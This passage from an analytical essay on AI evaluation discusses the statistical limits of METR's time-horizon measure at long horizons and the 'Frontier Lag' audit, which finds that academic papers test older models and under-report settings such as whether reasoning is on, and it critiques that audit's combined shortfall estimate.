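| 9 | 203 hours |

If a better scaffold solved one more task, the horizon might rise by 17 hours or by 124, and the same rise could happen by chance. METR's actual curve is somewhat more stable because it uses the results from all its tasks, but METR still has to guess how quickly success falls off beyond the longest ones. A comparison of scaffolds at horizons this long could miss a large difference or report one that doesn't exist. This problem didn't affect METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage, because the models it tested had horizons of a few hours.

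METR has since added longer tasks, which should raise the limit, though long tasks are expensive to calibrate. Stronger models will also reach the new limit eventually, and a surprise would matter most for the strongest models.

Academic studies have the opposite problem. They mostly describe models that have already been surpassed. *Frontier Lag* searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. It placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Among the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

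Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points on this index. At that pace, 10.45 points is about a year of progress. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so *Frontier Lag* estimated it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those studies may have been done more carefully than most, or the estimated dates may be too late.

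Missing details hinder estimates of untapped ability as much as old models do. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the settings. The conclusions in about half of the abstracts were also about "AI" in general, so a result from one weak set-up can look like a limit on the whole field.

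To illustrate how such shortfalls could combine, *Frontier Lag* multiplies the fractions of performance that remain after each one. Nine choices that each preserve 95% of a model's performance would leave 63%, and nine that each preserve 90% would leave 39%. With fractions taken partly from published comparisons, the result is about 12%. That figure is an unreliable estimate of the gap because its factor for tools comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, which includes the difference between the two models, and three other factors have similar flaws. The multiplication also assumes that the losses are independent, although one improvement can often make up for the lack of another.

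*Frontier Lag* also says METR showed that elicitation matters much more than the model version. This fits METR's 2024 results only if "elicitation" includes OpenAI's own post-training, since the scaffolds added just 8 points. The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of their negative results would turn positive with a current model and good elicitation.
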